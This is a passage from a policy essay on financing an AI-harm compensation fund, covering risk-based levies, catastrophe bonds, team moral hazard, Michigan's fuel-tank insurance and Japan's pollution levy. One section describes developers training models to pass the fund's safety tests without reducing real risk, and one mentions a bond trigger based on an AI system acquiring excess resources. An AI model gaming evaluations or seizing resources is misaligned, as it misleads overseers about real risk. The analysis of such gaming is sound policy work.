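The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may earn little when other companies use it, because they can run it on their own computers and keep what their customers pay. Charging the developer at release avoids having to collect later, as long as the law can be enforced against the developer.

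*Defunct developers.* A company can go bankrupt while thousands of copies of its model remain in use. The nuclear pool still includes a closed reactor, Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, but the reactor's owner still exists. A fund cannot bill a company that no longer exists, so it should collect a deposit for future harm while the developer is solvent. If a released model has an expected loss of $10 million a year for five years, the deposit would be $50 million, or slightly less to allow for interest. Anyone who buys the weights from a bankrupt developer should take over its obligations.

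What remains has to come from someone else. If the fund spreads it over the other developers, each of their bills is multiplied by

1 / (1 − u)

where u is the uncollectable share. When u is 20%, everybody else pays 25% more, and when it is 50%, they pay double. This gives the developers a reason to support enforcement against those who don't pay, but it also gives them a reason to leave the country themselves, which would raise u further. A limit of 1.5 times a developer's own share would stop the increase once u reached one third.

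Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers in data centres, are a better first choice. They are fewer and wealthier than the businesses that deploy models, they can measure how much their customers run, and they can refuse to host a model. Suppose a foreign open-weight model has an expected loss of $40 million a year, and cloud providers host 80% of its use. The fund would charge them $32 million in proportion to that use. The remaining $8 million would be attributable to private machines, which the fund cannot observe. The charge should apply only to models whose developers have not paid. Cloud providers would then have a reason to prefer models whose levies are paid, and their customers would see the difference in price.

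The charge would be hard to apply because a model is difficult to identify once a customer has modified and renamed it. Providers would also have to inspect what their customers run, which many customers would resist. Some criminals would move to their own machines, where the most dangerous use may already take place. Expected loss is therefore not quite proportional to hosted use, so the provider of a homework assistant would pay too much.

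Public money should cover what is left. Solvent developers did not create the risk of a model from abroad any more than taxpayers did, and a government can at least decide whether to restrict such models. The law should state how much the government will pay. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider further compensation after a nuclear disaster, but it does not specify a source for the money. A similar promise would not help victims of an AI disaster if Congress then failed to agree.

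### Catastrophe bonds for the largest losses

Investors could provide some of the money before a disaster, so that developers don't have to set it aside. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes doing this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

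The coupon has to be much higher than the expected loss, because investors want a reward for bearing a risk that nobody can estimate well. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand four to six times that amount on top:

2% + 4 × 2% = 10%

2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only a sixth of a $30 billion disaster, but the fund would have that money even if no developer was still solvent.

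Reti and Weil would also make each developer's coupon depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. The index would require much the same evidence as the fund's safety bands and would be just as hard to get right. If bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, Reti and Weil would infer that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might just be unable to judge the risk, or might dislike losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. Reti and Weil recognise the second problem and suggest that investors could offset it by betting against technology shares.

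A bond also needs a precise trigger for payment. Waiting for a court to award damages makes the payout accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick, but the payout may not match the damage. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain sum. Reti and Weil warn that this could weaken each developer's incentive to be safe, since all of them would share the cost of one developer's failure.

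That drawback is smaller if the fund, rather than each developer, issues the bond. The fund could divide the cost of the coupon among developers by risk share, so riskier developers would pay more every year. The industry-wide trigger would work even when nobody knew which model had caused the losses. Counting the losses would still take time, so the fund might release part of the money as soon as independent assessors estimated that losses had passed the threshold.

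Bonds make most sense for the top layer, which the fund would need only after everything below it had run out. In the $30 billion hospital attack, the responsible developer might pay the first $2 billion, a reserve the next $3 billion, the other developers $15 billion over several years, a bond $5 billion, and the government the last $5 billion. At the prices Reti and Weil expect, the bond would cost $500 million to $700 million a year. But if investors would lose only 0.2% in an average year, the same formula with the higher multiple gives a coupon of 1.4%, or $70 million. They would probably demand more, since nobody could prove to them that the average loss was 0.2% rather than 2%.

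## Whether the levy makes developers safer

Bonds and reserves help pay victims, but they don't prevent disasters. A levy can prevent them only if making models safer saves a developer enough money to justify the cost.

### How much a developer saves

Under a fixed-total levy, a developer pays F × r/R. Because R includes the developer's own r, a cut in r shrinks both numbers, and the developer's share falls more slowly than its risk. For a small cut, the saving per dollar of expected loss prevented is

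(F / R) × (1 − s)

Suppose F and R are both $200 million and a developer has a 40% share, so it pays $80 million. If it cuts its expected loss by a dollar, its levy falls by only 60 cents, which its rivals pay instead. A developer with a 5% share would save 95 cents for the same cut, so the incentive is weakest for the company that creates the most risk.

The saving also depends on how much of the improvement the raters detect. If the rating reflects only 30% of it, the developer with the 40% share saves 18 cents per dollar of expected harm it prevents. A project that costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm would then cut the developer's levy by only $900,000 and lose money. Broad safety bands can reduce the saving further, because a developer in the middle band that cuts its risk by a third probably stays in that band and saves nothing.

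If all developers cut their expected losses by 20%, their shares stay the same and nobody's levy falls. Each still has a reason to improve, because it would pay more if it fell behind, but as a group they would save money by agreeing not to improve. The rule also discourages them from helping each other. When a rival's expected loss falls by a dollar, a developer's levy rises by (F/R) × s, or 40 cents in the example. If the developer gave its rivals a monitoring tool that cut their combined expected loss by $10 million, its levy would rise by about $4 million. The rule therefore works against the peer monitoring and shared safety tools that Friedman hopes for.

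A fixed-rate levy of one dollar per dollar of expected loss avoids these problems. A developer saves a full dollar for each dollar it cuts from its expected loss, whatever its share, and loses nothing by helping a rival do the same. The disadvantage is that revenue depends on the ratings. If total rated losses fall by 20%, revenue falls from $200 million to $160 million. This does no harm if claims fall as well, but if the developers have only learned to pass the tests, the fund is $40 million short.

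Much of the difference between the two levies disappears if the fund resets F every year to match the claims it expects. F then equals R, and each developer pays r. The discount of 1 − s matters when F cannot fall with the risk, such as when the fund is building a reserve of a set size or collecting for a disaster that has already happened. A fixed rate therefore suits the yearly levy better than a fixed total, which suits retrospective assessments.

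The table gives the savings per dollar of expected loss prevented, for a developer with 40% of both the activity and the risk, when F equals R and the ratings are accurate:

| Levy | It takes more care | It reduces its activity | All developers take equally more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, by risk share | 60 cents | 60 cents | nothing |
| Fixed rate of $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Fixed total, by market share | nothing | 60 cents | nothing |

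A pure market-share levy, like the rule in the DES cases, rewards a developer for doing less but never for being more careful.

### Why no exact division of a joint loss is enough

These savings assume that raters can estimate each developer's risk separately. For the hospital attack, which any of four models could have written, raters may be able to do little more than divide the loss afterward. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies the same problem in a team whose members share their output and cannot see how hard the others work. If the shares always add up exactly to the total output, no division gives every member the full incentive to work.

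For a loss L, let tᵢ(L) be what developer i has to pay, with

t₁(L) + t₂(L) + … + tₙ(L) = L

A developer weighs the full harm only if it pays a dollar more whenever L rises by a dollar. If all n developers do this, together they pay n dollars more for each extra dollar the victims lose. Border (2004) points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theorem, that this is not yet a proof, because a payment rule could jump at some value of L. The full proof covers such rules too. Because nobody knows who was careless, the rule has to punish every developer enough to deter it, and the punishments add up to more than the extra loss.

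Suppose each of four developers could spend $3 million on a safeguard that reduces their joint expected loss by $10 million. If they split losses equally, a developer that installs the safeguard spends $3 million to save itself $2.5 million, so none of them installs it. Together, the four safeguards would cost $12 million and reduce expected losses by $40 million.

The economist Kathleen Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published in a journal in 1988) proposes a solution to this problem for farm pollution, where inspectors can measure the chemicals in a river but not what runs off each field. The authorities set a pollution target for the river. Each farm pays a tax proportional to the total pollution above the target, and receives a subsidy when pollution is below it. The authorities can add a fixed penalty for missing the target, or use the penalty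 alone. With the right rates, each farm bears the full cost of the damage from its own extra pollution. Under this scheme, each developer in the AI example would save $10 million by spending $3 million on the safeguard, so all four would install it.

Payments then no longer match the loss. After a joint loss of $100 million, the four developers would pay $400 million. The fund could give each developer a credit of $75 million, set in advance, so that payments total $100 million if the loss is as expected. But if the loss is only $60 million, the fund owes each developer $15 million on top of what it owes the victims. If the loss is $200 million, the fund collects $500 million. Someone outside the group has to cover the shortfalls and take the surpluses. Holmstrom assigns this role to a "principal", which for a compensation fund would have to be the government.

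Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, describes two limits of such group charges. They work only if there are few enough payers for each to see that it affects the total, which would be true of five frontier developers but not of a million motorists. The charges can also be far larger than the harm a company did, which looks unfair and may drive some companies out of the industry. Karp shows that adjusting the rate over time can remove the second problem. If the regulator raises the rate when pollution is above the target and lowers it when pollution is below, companies have another reason to pollute less, because a lower rate reduces their future bills. If they are patient enough, or the rate adjusts fast enough, each ends up paying less than it would if charged for its own pollution alone.

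That result depends on the regulator being able to measure the total continuously, as it can with pollution in a river. Joint losses from AI might be zero for ten years and then $30 billion, and no developer could pay a group charge on that scale. Charging each developer for the whole loss could still work for smaller, more regular joint harms, such as fraud that criminals commit with whichever model is convenient.

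An exact division can work if the payers dislike risk enough. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the team does badly. A fund could draw lots after a joint loss to decide which developer pays nothing, but a legislature is unlikely to accept a compensation scheme in which chance decides who pays.

### The fuel tanks of Michigan

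The best evidence that risk-based charges prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared states that covered leaks through a flat-fee public fund with a state that switched to private insurance.

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, either from an insurer or from a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. Owners in these funds typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was, and a tax of about a cent per gallon of motor fuel covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so its tank owners had to buy private insurance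 from July 1995.

Private premiums varied widely with risk. In 2004, one large insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak added 10% to 20%. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks saved about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing the work forward cost about $2,700.

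They used state records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leak rates before and after the switch:

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, which is 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years that comes to about 3,200 leaks, which would have cost around $400 million to clean up.

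About half of the difference from Illinois came from sites that stayed open. Owners of these sites in Michigan got rid of tanks, especially old ones, while owners of similar sites in Illinois kept theirs. The other half came from sites that closed. Those in Michigan had leaked more often, although the proportion of sites that closed was no larger than in Illinois. Risk-based premiums seem to have made owners more careful and removed the most dangerous activity, which is what a levy on a × h should do.

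The estimated effect depends on the method of comparison. Michigan started with the most leaks, so it had the most room to improve. The estimate of 3,200 leaks prevented assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same amount as Illinois's. If it had instead fallen by the same percentage, it would have reached 3.50, and the switch would have prevented about 2,000 leaks. The estimate also comes from a single state, and Yin and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

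The study cannot separate the effect of prices from the other things insurers do. Michigan's insurers also gave owners reasons to use particular maintenance companies, and one major insurer refused to cover the oldest type of tank system. By contrast, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the economists that state funds often paid even when an owner had broken the technical rules, because cleaning up the leak mattered more. An AI compensation fund would be in the same position as the state funds because it cannot refuse to pay patients when a developer was careless, so it depends more heavily on the price to make developers safer.

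Michigan's owners may have hidden leaks rather than prevented them, since a reported leak now raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think hidden leaks are unlikely to explain the result. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, buyers normally test the soil before buying a station, and the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day. AI incidents are easier to hide because they leave no polluted soil for a buyer to find.

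The tank insurers had two more advantages over anyone rating AI. They knew which features of a tank cause leaks, and they had plenty of data because there were several leaks a year for every 100 sites. Everyday harms from AI answers, and later perhaps damage by agents, may come to resemble fuel leaks in this respect. Together, the study and the research on workplace injuries suggest that a risk-based levy is fairly likely to reduce such harms, but the study provides much less evidence about catastrophes.

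Many gas stations are small businesses that a serious leak could bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can work for them when fines and safety mandates do not, because small firms escape fines by declaring bankruptcy and ignore the mandates. A levy shares insurance's advantage over fines, because a developer pays it while still solvent.

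### Japan's levy for victims of air pollution

Japan has run a fund much like the proposed one since 1974. It compensates people who developed asthma, bronchitis or similar diseases after living or working in heavily polluted areas, and they don't have to prove whose smoke made them ill. Factories and power stations pay 80% of the cost through a levy on their emissions of sulphur oxides, and a tax on motor vehicles has supplied the rest. Matsuno and Ueta (1999), in *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan*, explain how the government set the rate:

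rate = compensation expected next year / emissions last year

This is a fixed-total levy. If compensation is ¥100 billion and emissions are a billion cubic metres, the rate is ¥100 per cubic metre. If every factory halves its emissions, the rate doubles to ¥200 and every bill stays the same, because people who are already ill still need the money. In practice, the rate climbed because emissions fell after the early 1970s while the number of claims grew as more people heard of the scheme. By 1987, emitters in the most polluted areas paid between ¥741 and ¥1,877 per kilogram of sulphur dioxide, compared with ¥339 under Sweden's sulphur tax in 1991.

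A single factory still had good reason to cut its emissions. Between 8,000 and 9,000 installations paid the levy, so most had a tiny share s. Because 1 − s was then close to 1, they saved nearly the full rate on each unit of emissions they cut. The incentive could even be too strong, because present emitters were paying for damage from earlier pollution, so the rate could exceed the harm from one more unit of emissions.

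Researchers disagree about whether the levy reduced pollution. Matsuno and Ueta compared the levy with the cost of cleaner fuel at power stations in Osaka. At the largest, the levy for 1975 would have justified cutting emissions only to about 15 cubic metres per kilolitre of fuel. The station emitted 0.95, because the power company had signed a much stricter agreement with the prefecture. By 1980 natural gas had become the cheapest fuel there, and burning it reduced emissions anyway. The levy did seem to affect smaller factories near Osaka from about 1980, because direct controls on them were looser and cleaner fuel no longer cost much more.

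An AI levy would probably follow this pattern. It would add little where the law already requires a safeguard, but it could make a difference where the rules are loose or hard to write. It would also work better if developers knew the rate in advance, unlike the Japanese companies, which learned theirs only after they had released the smoke.

Japan's experience also shows the problem with charging companies for old damage. The government stopped certifying new air pollution victims in 1988, but about 8,100 operators still pay 80% of the cost of benefits, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *The charge for pollution load*. If an AI fund worked this way, a company that entered the market in 2035 would pay for models that its competitors released in 2027. The fund could avoid most of this by charging developers for long-lasting harm when they release a model.

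### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

An insurer can make its customers more careful by charging each one according to its risk, inspecting their safety measures, leaving them with part of every loss and refusing to insure the worst cases. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when these tools outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. By that test, a national fund with a flat tax is about the worst arrangement, because it covers the losses and uses none of the tools.

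Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few largest developers against catastrophes. The law would have to require this cover, because Trout doesn't expect the developers to set up such an insurer themselves. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Friedman (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) is more optimistic and suggests that developers with a share in each other's losses might form mutuals voluntarily, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

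*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (September 2026), argues for a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They consider the courts too slow for the task. Most lawsuits also end in a settlement between lawyers, so no expert investigates what went wrong. Their article *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* takes as its model the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged building in brick and spread good fire-prevention practice. The comparison fits in one way, because a careless householder could burn down the whole street, but an inspector could see at a glance whether a house was made of brick, and the safety of an AI system is harder to check.

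Trout, Kvist and Dattani all have a commercial interest in the idea. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that Kvist and Dattani helped to found. A note to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that Trout finished the underlying research before joining the company, which did not fund it.

The members of a mutual would have the same reason to watch each other as the developers in Friedman's scheme. But they would also all want low premiums. If the mutual is the only insurer, no competitor will expose it for rating all its members as safer than they are. Some of its directors should therefore come from outside the industry, and the fund should be able to see its inspection reports.

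A mutual could not replace the fund either, because it pays only what its members owe. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance will not track risk unless the law holds companies liable for the harm they cause. The mutual could insure each developer's retained first loss, and the fund could pay for untraceable harms and for losses above the mutual's limit.

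### Whether a crude price is better than none

Many scholars doubt that insurers can make their customers safer. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurance failed to do so. According to Trout, such critics point to insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, and to others that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff made the same argument about AI, using cybersecurity as a precedent. Their doubts also apply to a levy, because a fund can't reward a developer for becoming safer if nobody can work out how risky that developer is.

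Weil and Arnold go further and argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because no one can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, and expect that victims will usually be able to trace a harm to a particular AI system. When a harm can be traced and the developer can pay, liability is the better tool, and a fund that can recover its payouts from the responsible developer has much the same effect. In the remaining cases, the only alternatives to charging developers by a rough estimate of their risk are to charge them without regard to risk or not to charge them at all.

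Even a rough price can limit how much developers do. Trout concedes that insurers find it harder to assess a company's level of care than its level of activity, and thinks that insurers who can correct the first will usually be able to correct the second. Suppose a training run has an expected loss of $1 million if the developer is careful and $9 million if the developer is careless. The insurer cannot tell which developers are careful, so it charges both kinds $3 million.

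| Developer | Value of the run to it | Decision with no charge | Decision with a $3 million charge | Best decision for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $2 million | go ahead | cancel | cancel |
| Careless | $5 million | go ahead | go ahead | cancel |
| Careful | $2 million | go ahead | cancel | go ahead |
| Careful | $5 million | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead |

The charge stops one harmful run and one useful run. If the four cases are equally common, it is worth having, because it prevents a net loss of $7 million and gives up a net benefit of $1 million. But it gives neither developer a reason to be more careful, and greater care accounted for half of Michigan's improvement. The three safety bands would do better if raters put most developers in the right band.

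### How developers could lower the levy without lowering the risk

When the levy depends on a rating, developers will look for the cheapest way to improve the rating, which may not be the safest. The simplest way is to train a model specifically to do well on the fund's tests. Suppose a developer that accounts for $80 million of the industry's $200 million expected loss trains its model to refuse requests like those in the tests. Its rated loss halves to $40 million, but its true expected loss falls by only $4 million. If the levy must raise a fixed total of $200 million, the developer's bill falls from $80 million to $50 million and its rivals pay the other $30 million. If the levy instead charges one dollar per dollar of rated loss, the developer saves $40 million and the fund collects $36 million less than the industry's true expected loss.

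The fund can make this harder by keeping its tests secret, replacing them often and paying outside attackers for each successful attack. It should also hire the testers itself. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for private verification bodies because nobody in the system would lose money over a wrong rating. The article contrasts them with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund the institute, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes. A compensation fund also pays claims, but it has less reason than an insurer to want accurate ratings if it can always bill developers for a shortfall.

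Developers could also move the danger to something the fund does not rate. Suppose a developer has $5 million to spend on safety. It could secure the agents it uses internally, preventing $20 million of expected loss, or improve its chatbot's medical answers, preventing $8 million. If the fund rates only the chatbot, the levy rewards the worse choice. Japan's levy had a similar gap, because it covered sulphur oxides but not nitrogen oxides, which probably also harmed people's lungs. An AI fund should charge for an unrated activity at the highest plausible rate until the developer supplies evidence that the activity is safer, which would give the developer a reason to ask for a rating.

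Some companies will try to change the formula instead of improving their score. In the earlier example with three accounts, developer A paid $112 million a year, but would have paid $80 million if the fund had counted only compute. A would gain from spending up to $32 million a year lobbying for that rule, and B, which would pay the difference, would gain from spending as much to stop it. A formula can also stop achieving its purpose without any lobbying. Japan wanted emitters in the polluted areas to pay at least half of the levy, so it set their rate at nine times the rate elsewhere. Emissions then fell faster in those areas, but the government did not change the ratio. From 1979 those emitters paid less than half, and after a later change in the law they paid about a third. The law behind an AI levy should state what each weight is meant to achieve and require the agency to check on fixed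 dates whether it does.

The last danger is that the levy protects the largest developers from competition. Gas station owners made this argument in the 1980s, warning that compulsory private insurance would close many small stations. Their fear turned out to be exaggerated in Michigan, where the proportion of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points between 1990 and 2003, compared with 57 in Illinois, which kept its public fund. But tank insurance cost a station only $1,000 to $3,000 a year more, while setting up a station cost at least $100,000.

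For AI, the bigger obstacle is likely to be the cost of proving that a model is safe. If outside tests cost $10 million for any capable model, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on tests, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%. An established developer might welcome more expensive tests. The fund should pay for the tests out of the levy, so that the cost falls on developers in proportion to their risk. It should not exempt new companies from the rating, because a large developer could then pay a small one to train its most dangerous model.

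## A levy for four developers, calculated and tested

Suppose four frontier developers have to raise $1,000 million for a compensation fund in one year. The developers and their numbers are invented. Developer A accounts for half of the industry's activity and is the most careful. B is smaller, and its hazard rate is set at 1 as the baseline. C has weaker safeguards, and its record is worse than its rating predicted. D accounts for only 5% of the activity, but it publishes its models' weights and has few safeguards, so a unit of its activity is five times as dangerous as a unit of A's.

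A real fund would do this calculation separately for everyday harm, damage by agents, and catastrophes, and would leave the incident modifier out of the catastrophe account. A single account is enough to show how changes affect each developer's bill.

### Why $1,000 million

The size of the fund is an assumption too, but the industry could afford it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The levy would be about 0.8% of the two together. Neither company makes an operating profit at present, but a bill of a few hundred million dollars would hardly change that. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9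 billion in the third quarter (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

A law that set the fund's size as a percentage of revenue would need its own definition of revenue. Dina notes that the two companies treat sales through cloud partners differently: these sales are part of Anthropic's reported revenue, but for some of them OpenAI reports just the portion it receives. Identical sales could therefore add more to one company's levy base than to the other's.

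Insurance prices suggest a figure of the same order of magnitude. Trout would require each leading developer to carry about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover, or at least about $8 billion for four. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $8 billion of cover would cost $480 million to $800 million a year. Ordinary cyber insurance with the same limits would cost $4 million to $40 million.

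The comparison is rough, because insurers probably wouldn't sell $2 billion of cover at 10%. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere beyond $500 million per developer. Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, so the expected loss may be well below these premiums. A levy of $1,000 million, or 12.5% of the $8 billion, therefore probably overestimates yearly claims. It would still take 30 years to pay for a $30 billion disaster.

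### The bills for one year

The fund multiplies each developer's activity by its hazard rate and its incident modifier. For A this gives 50 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 38 units of risk. B has 30 units, C has 28.8 and D has 20, for a total of 116.8. Each unit costs $1,000 million / 116.8, or $8.56 million, so A pays 38 times that amount. The last three columns are in millions of dollars:

| Developer | Activity | Hazard rate | Modifier | Levy by activity alone | Levy by activity × hazard rate | Levy with modifiers |
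|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 500 | 350.9 | 325.3 |
| B | 30 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 300 | 263.2 | 256.8 |
| C | 15 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 150 | 210.5 | 246.6 |
| D | 5 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 50 | 175.4 | 171.2 |

The hazard rates change the bills far more than the modifiers do. Applying the hazard rates more than triples D's bill and cuts A's by $149.1 million. The modifiers then change C's bill by $36.1 million and the others by less.

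The fund leaves D's rating unchanged, with a modifier of 1.00, because D has no usable record, not because its record is average. Nobody can monitor the copies of its models that run on private machines. B's modifier is also 1.00, but its bill falls by $6.4 million when the fund applies the modifiers, because C's bad record adds more units to the total than A's good record removes. This makes each unit slightly cheaper.

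In what follows, the fund expects to pay out the same $1,000 million that it collects, so a unit of risk stands for $8.56 million of expected loss. Here are the bills after each of five changes, in millions of dollars:

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325.3 | 256.8 | 246.6 | 171.2 |
| B halves its hazard rate | 373.3 | 147.3 | 282.9 | 196.5 |
| All four halve their hazard rates | 325.3 | 256.8 | 246.6 | 171.2 |
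| D's hazard rate is 2, not 4 | 355.8 | 280.9 | 269.7 | 93.6 |
| D's hazard rate is 8, not 4 | 277.8 | 219.3 | 210.5 | 292.4 |
| D is out of reach | 392.6 | 309.9 | 297.5 | 0 |

### B halves its hazard rate

B would send its test results to the fund's administrator, who would have to decide whether to believe them. If the administrator does, B's levy falls by $109.5 million. A, C and D, which have changed nothing, then get bills 14.7% higher than last year's, so all three will ask to see B's results.

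At a fixed rate of $8.56 million per unit, B would save $128.4 million, equal to all of the expected loss it prevented. Under the fixed total, it would save only 85% of that, because its improvement raises the price of a unit to $9.82 million. So if halving the hazard rate cost B $120 million a year, the project would prevent more harm than it cost, but B would lose $10.5 million under the fixed total by going ahead.

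A cap on yearly change would limit the increases for the other three, but a poorly designed cap would do more harm than good. If no bill could rise or fall by more than 10%, B would save only $25.7 million in the first year. If the cap limited only increases, B would keep its saving, but a developer that had grown or become more dangerous would get the same protection as one that hadn't.

Growth can be very fast in this industry. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If C's activity grew tenfold while everything else stayed the same, its levy should rise to $766.0 million. A 10% cap would hold it at $271.2 million, and the fund would have to raise the other $494.7 million elsewhere.

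The cap should therefore apply to the price of a unit of risk. Each developer then pays in full for changes in its own size, rating and record, and the cap limits only increases caused by other developers. If the price can rise by at most 10% a year, B's improvement raises it to $9.42 million instead of $9.82 million. A pays $357.9 million, B pays $141.3 million, and the fund covers the $41.3 million shortfall from its reserve. B's saving also grows to $115.6 million, so the cap brings the levy a little closer to a fixed rate.

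### Every developer halves its hazard rate

If all four developers submit good test results in the same year, each gets the same bill as before. The developers will object that they paid for an improvement that did not lower their bills. The administrator still collects $1,000 million while claims fall towards $500 million.

The repair is a reserve with a target size, and a rule that lets the total fall when the reserve is full. One simple version is

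F = expected claims + (target reserve − actual reserve) / 5

Suppose the reserve is exactly at its target of $2,000 million. In the year of the improvement, the fund collects $1,000 million and pays out $500 million, so the reserve grows to $2,500 million. The next year's total is 500 − 100 = $400 million, and A's bill drops from $325.3 million to $130.1 million. As the fund uses up the surplus, the total slowly climbs back to $500 million. One weakness is that the developers get their reward a year late.

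The rule depends on the estimate of expected claims. If the developers have only learned to pass the tests, claims stay at $1,000 million a year while the total drops to $500 million. Under this formula, the reserve would not run out until the eighth year, even if the administrator never corrected the estimate. That is plenty of time for everyday harms, because the administrator would see the mistake in the claims within months.

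Years without incidents are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, so the total for the catastrophe account should fall more slowly, perhaps by no more than a fifth each year. It should fall only after outside attackers have tried hard to reproduce the old failures.

### The raters misjudge D

The fund can't observe D's true hazard rate, so its administrator will probably have to work from competing reports. D's experts might put the rate at 2, the fund's own testers at 4, and a laboratory hired by A at 8. D should pay $93.6 million if its own experts are right, $171.2 million if the fund's testers are, and $292.4 million if A's laboratory is. The highest and lowest figures differ by $198.8 million, which is more than D's whole bill under the fund's estimate.

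A has a legitimate interest in the dispute, because it is paying $47.6 million too much if the rate is really 8. But A would hire the same laboratory if the rate were 4, so the administrator can't put much weight on who complains.

More tests of D's models would answer only part of the question. Anyone can download the weights, so testers don't need D's permission and can probe these models more freely than A's. But they can't find out how many people run the models or what those people have added or removed.

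Rating bands would end some of these arguments. Suppose the fund allows only the rates 1, 3 and 9 and puts each developer in the nearest band, with the borders at about 1.7 and 5.2. D then owes $135.7 million whether its true rate is 2 or 4, because both fall in the 3 band. But at a true rate of 8, D moves into the top band and owes $320.3 million, so arguments over the 5.2 border become fiercer.

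Bands also discard information the fund may have. A, B and C are all in the lowest band, although C's hazard rate is twice A's. C's bill falls from $246.6 million to $162.9 million, and A's rises to $429.9 million. B is already in the lowest band, so halving its hazard rate would save it nothing. Bands this wide therefore suit only the catastrophe account.

A minimum rate protects better against rating D too low. The fund could set it at, say, 3 for any capable model with public weights and few safeguards. If D's experts then persuaded the raters that the rate was 2, D would still pay $134.2 million. The minimum should apply until D can show how people use its models, since the fund lacks that evidence.

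D also needs a real right of appeal, which requires access to the data behind its rating. It should get the testers' results, the method for turning them into a rate, and an auditor's certificate for the part of the total that comes from its rivals' confidential figures. Rivals should also be able to appeal against D's rating, because they pay more if an error favours D.

D should pay during the appeal, or every developer would appeal to delay payment. If D wins and its rate falls to 2, the fund owes it $77.6 million. Under a strict fixed total, the administrator would have to send A, B and C new bills for a year they had already closed. It is simpler to take the refund from the reserve and apply the corrected rate starting the next year.

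A's hazard rating deserves at least as much scrutiny as D's, even though A is the safest of the four per unit of activity and D has by far the highest hazard rate, because an error in A's rating changes its levy by more dollars. If A's hazard rate is wrong by a factor of two, its correct levy is either $194.3 million or $491.0 million, a range of $296.7 million. The same error for D gives a range of $198.8 million.

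### D does not pay

D might not respond to a bill sent abroad, or it might respond but not have the money. Trout put the annualised revenue of Mistral, a French developer, at about $30 million in 2025. A company of that size couldn't pay $171.2 million even if it wanted to.

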